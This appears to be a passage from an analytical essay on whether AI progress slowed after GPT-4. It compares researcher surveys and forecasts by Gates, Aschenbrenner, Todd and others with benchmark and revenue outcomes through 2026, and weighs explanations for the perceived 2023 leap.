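Surveys have also asked researchers how fast they want AI to progress. In 2023, about 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27 percent chose the current speed and 38 percent chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier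 AI. The wording and samples differ, so the two results do not establish a trend. They do suggest that few researchers in 2026 thought the technology had stalled, since there would be little point in slowing it down if it had.

Expected dates for general AI continued to move closer after GPT-4, or at least did not move back. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. These two figures don't show how much of the change came before GPT-4's release.

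AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024, a few weeks after the press reports about OpenAI's Orion. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which appears to present that round, describes the researchers' view of advanced AI in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Mathematics may have been an exception. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the median for the December 2024 survey as about 2054. The two figures may not be calculated in the same way, but they don't suggest that a year of new models had made researchers more hopeful about mathematics. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026,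 and OpenAI had announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem that September.

### Gates and Aschenbrenner on the year after GPT-4

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, was an early doubter. In October 2023 he told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4* reports that he knew many good people at OpenAI who disagreed, including Sam Altman, and admitted he could be wrong.

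GPT-5, released in August 2025, was much better than GPT-4. It scores about 24 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a far larger gain than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Gates was closer to right about the months just after his interview, because the best score on the index hardly rose until the spring of 2024. In his defence, OpenAI built GPT-5 with reasoning training, which it had not used in any model released by the time he spoke. But GPT-4.5, which was mainly a larger model without that training, also clearly beat GPT-4.

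Some people nevertheless thought that GPT-5 had proved him right. Windows Central's *Bill Gates' 2-Year Prediction* suggested that he might have foreseen the model's disappointing launch. A fault in the component that chose between quick answers and slow reasoning had made GPT-5 seem less intelligent than it was. Users were also likely to compare it with the reasoning models they had used the week before. But Gates's prediction was about GPT-4, which was by then more than two years old, and few people clearly remembered what it could not do.

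On the first anniversary of GPT-4's release, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, predicted that AI progress would speed up. He hoped everyone had enjoyed some time to relax, because the past year would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come" (reposted by Willison, 2024, on 16 March 2024). Gary Marcus, who wrote about diminishing returns the following month, agreed that the past year had been slow, but the two disagreed about whether the slow pace would continue.

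So far Aschenbrenner has been right. On Epoch AI's index and in METR's time horizons, the next twelve months brought many times as much progress as the twelve before. The result is close only on Chatbot Arena, where the top rating rose by 35 points in the year after GPT-4's release and by about 41 from the end of 2025 to late November 2026. Aschenbrenner worked at a company that was developing reasoning models, so he may have known things that Marcus did not. He also shared his employer's interest in predicting rapid progress, and outsiders in March 2024 could not tell whether his prediction reflected inside knowledge or loyalty to the company.

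The view that returns diminished after GPT-4 persisted even after the evidence no longer supported a pause. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport argues that AI companies continued to scale up their models after GPT-4, gained less and less from doing so, and turned to post-training, which brought narrower improvements. The claim about narrower improvements has some support, since reasoning models gained most in mathematics and programming. But the claim that companies continued to scale up fits poorly with estimates of training compute. Compute for the leading models grew little in the two and a half years after GPT-4, so for most of that time companies had hardly tried the large increases that Newport thinks had stopped working.

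### Forecasts scored against 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd published the most direct comparison of forecasts with outcomes on 24 October 2026. He first reviewed his own March 2025 article, which estimated where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026 if they continued. He judged about three of those estimates to be on track and three or four too slow. He then reviewed the formal forecasts he had made since August 2025 as a member of LEAP, a panel that regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the public.

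| Quantity | Common forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
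| Yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all frontier developers | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Todd had also given a range for each forecast. By his count, three of the five outcomes fell or seemed set to fall within his range, and his other two forecasts were much too slow. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though not by much. What they expected within six months usually happened within six to eighteen months.

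Todd's comparison is useful for seeing the direction of forecasters' errors, but it measures their skill only roughly. It mostly notes whether each outcome was above or below the forecast and whether it fell inside the range, so a forecaster who gave very wide ranges would look good. The misses are also not independent, because a single speedup in reasoning would push mathematics and programming scores past everyone's forecasts at once. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

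The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd himself had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a major open problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to expect what happened. Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

Two of Todd's explanations for his mistakes bear on the slowdown debate. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or whether progress would return to its earlier pace, so he often made forecasts halfway between the two. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. In log-odds, those gains are 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.20 for a rise from 10 to 12 percent.

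Forecasts for 2025 alone were considerably better. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that asked people at the end of 2024, amid talk that scaling had hit a wall, to predict the main measures of AI progress for 2025. The survey collected 421 usable responses between 30 November and 20 January, during which OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were mostly close. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

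The two results are consistent if the larger surprise came in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, a forecast halfway between the old pace (8.3 points a year) and the new one (15.5) would have been about 12 points a year. The index rose by 12.4 points in 2025, close to that forecast, and by about 19 in the first ten months of 2026, well above it.

A few people expected too much progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, divided actual progress on each numerical prediction by the progress in the scenario. It put the overall pace in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's, and in July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 percent after more data arrived. Even this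 scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Forecasts of broad scenarios are harder to score than numerical forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert on the panel gave a 23 percent chance to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI develops new cancer cures by itself, and a 28 percent chance to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. A reader objected that the organisers had misdescribed the answers to this question, so the percentages may be unreliable.

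### A first meeting with language models

People remember 2023 as the exceptional year, but most measures do not show that it was. One possible explanation is that most people had never used a language model before ChatGPT. That winter they went from having no such tool to having one, and no later model could repeat that change.

Two pieces of evidence support this indirectly. Merali estimates that even a model of 2020 size would have given translators over half the benefit of a 2024 model. In Chatbot Arena's blind votes, people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 only modestly, which suggests that the difference between those two models was probably not what astonished the public.

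None of these studies asked people what had impressed them. A good test would compare newcomers with people who had used language models since 2020. If novelty were the whole explanation, the experienced users should remember 2023 as an ordinary year. The closest group to these experienced users is the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, who knew the field well and still brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years. Some of them may have paid little attention to language models before ChatGPT, or may have been influenced by the public's excitement. Even so, their answers make it unlikely that novelty explains everything.

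### GPT-4's early training

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety document it published with the model. It released ChatGPT three months later, then waited another 104 days to release GPT-4. To outsiders, OpenAI seemed to have produced a much better model in those 104 days.

The release dates are well documented, but their effect on people's impressions is conjecture, and it is smaller than it first appears. OpenAI had also held back ChatGPT's underlying model, which it finished in early 2022, so that model and GPT-4 were perhaps five to seven months apart inside the company and three and a half months apart in public. The shorter public gap made the step look up to twice as fast as it was. Far more of the apparent speed came from people having missed the earlier models, which is largely the novelty explanation again. GPT-3 had been available to programmers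 since 2020, so someone who first heard of the technology in December 2022 saw almost three years of work in the 104 days between the two releases.

GPT-4's early training date also makes the pause that followed longer. The next model to lead Epoch AI's index was Claude 3 Opus, which was barely ahead of GPT-4. The public waited about a year for it, but anyone at OpenAI who had used GPT-4 in August 2022 waited a year and a half for a competitor to release a better model.

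Dating models by the end of their training would also change the yearly comparison. GPT-4 would become a 2022 model, and the index would show a gain of almost 17 points that year and hardly any in 2023. People remember 2023 as the best year, but it would have the smallest gain. This comparison is rough because developers rarely publish when they finished training a model, and later models would also shift by some months.

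### A year in the lead, then seven weeks

GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports an analysis by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee. o1 had the next-longest run, at just over three months. After Claude 3 Opus took first place in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

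When the leading model changes often, each new leader tends to beat the last by only a little, even if progress is fast. If the top score rose over those 17 changes from 126.6 (Claude 3 Opus) to about 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, the leader in summer 2026), the average gain was about 2 points, compared with about 7 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Someone who could only notice a difference of 5 points or more between successive models would have noticed GPT-4 but none of the non-reasoning models of 2024.

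GPT-4's long lead probably contributed to the impression that progress had slowed. For a year, rivals released one model after another, but each was at best about as good as one that people could already use. That would look like a plateau to anyone following the news, and the best available models did plateau for that year.

The index, if it is reliable, shows that progress came in small steps. The claim that this pattern shaped people's impressions is an inference, but researchers could test it. If it is right, someone who used GPT-4 in 2023, ignored AI for two years and then came back should report much faster progress than someone who used the models daily and tried every release, even though the daily user would know the models better.

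### Everyday questions

The remaining explanation is that GPT-4 already handled ordinary requests well, so later improvements appeared only on work most people never gave it. This is plausible because OpenAI itself said GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could be hard to tell apart in casual conversation, and a study found that the largest models of 2024 wrote political messages barely more persuasive than those of much smaller models.

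Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that everyday requests still revealed differences between GPT-4 and its successors during the period in dispute. After correction for length and formatting, o1's lead over GPT-4 is larger than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. Voters also rejected both answers about as often in August 2024 as in May 2023, whereas one would expect fewer such rejections if the models had nearly mastered what people asked of them.

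Arena's visitors come to test chatbots, so they may well ask harder questions than someone who wants a recipe or a polite email. The raw votes, without the correction, are also more compatible with the view that 2023 brought the larger gain. By 2024, then, everyday questions may have stopped revealing differences between models for some people and some tasks. In general chat, a clear sign of this appeared only in 2026, when the Arena's top rating rose about half as much as in earlier years while scores on harder tests rose faster than ever.
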